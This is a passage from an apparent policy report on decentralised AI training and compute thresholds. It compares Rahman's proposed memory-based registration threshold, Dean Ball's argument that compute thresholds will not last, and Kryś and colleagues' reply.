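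Rahman proposes counting memory as well as speed. A site that trains with DiLoCo normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, so its memory limits the model's size. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory, so a cluster of them could stay below a speed limit and still hold a very large model. Rahman would require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory built into AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would cut the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, and raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half.

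Rahman expects little inconvenience for other users, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes. Newer servers are a different matter. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes, so the eight that each Covenant-72B contributor needed come to:

8 × 180 = 1,440 gigabytes

Such a server would exceed the memory limit by itself, and it already exceeds the draft treaty's limit on computing power. As these machines become common, the registry would have to include many university departments and small companies. One passage of Rahman's paper sets the registration threshold at 4,000 gigabytes of memory, which a single server would not reach, but the paper's recommendation and its table of measures both use 1,280.

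### The dispute over compute thresholds

Dean Ball argues that compute thresholds won't last. He wrote *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* for the newsletter Hyperdimensional after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Some of his reasons don't involve splitting a training run. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed limit eventually applies to start-ups as well as the largest companies. Raising the limit doesn't solve this, because developers also learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Ball's example is that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks within 18 months of its release. Models that improve by reasoning for longer before they answer create a similar problem, because that extra computing isn't part of training.

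Ball also discusses cloud rules. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so lawmakers limit the checks to customers who use enough compute to train a large model. Anyone who wants to avoid the checks then knows how small to keep each part of a run. Ball thinks three or four parts might be enough in some cases, and expects the necessary methods to improve because nearly everyone in AI would benefit from them.

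When Ball wrote, it was unclear whether a run could span data centres owned by different companies, or use different kinds of chips. INTELLECT-1 and Google's mixed-chip tests have since shown that both are possible, at least for smaller models. This strengthens Ball's case against cloud thresholds. The case is weaker against the EU and California rules, because a developer who divides 10^26 operations among many sites has still used 10^26 operations. Splitting the run wouldn't make it legal, though it could help the developer hide a violation.

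Kryś and colleagues reject the broader conclusion that compute no longer matters, though they don't mention Ball. Low-communication training changes where the computing can happen but doesn't reduce how much of it a model needs. Large companies can adopt the same methods, and they have far more chips. They can also better afford the fast memory that accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the biggest companies to keep their lead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

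Kryś and colleagues address a different question from the one Ball raises about cloud customers, so both can be right. Ball's argument is about whether a government can recognise a large run from what it sees at one site. Kryś and colleagues' argument supports limiting who can get large numbers of chips, which works even if nobody can add up the FLOP of a particular run. They agree that splitting a run to avoid a threshold has become much more feasible, and they don't claim that current checks would catch it.

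They differ more on what governments should do. Ball thinks officials should assume that they don't control AI development and prepare society for its effects. He warns that strict controls would drive developers underground, as drug laws did with drugs. Kryś and colleagues would judge decentralised AI by how much risk it adds to what already exists, and accept that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier. They also suggest that governments give more weight in export controls to memory speed and to the equipment that connects chips inside a server. DiLoCo still requires both, since each site has to train its own copy of the model quickly.
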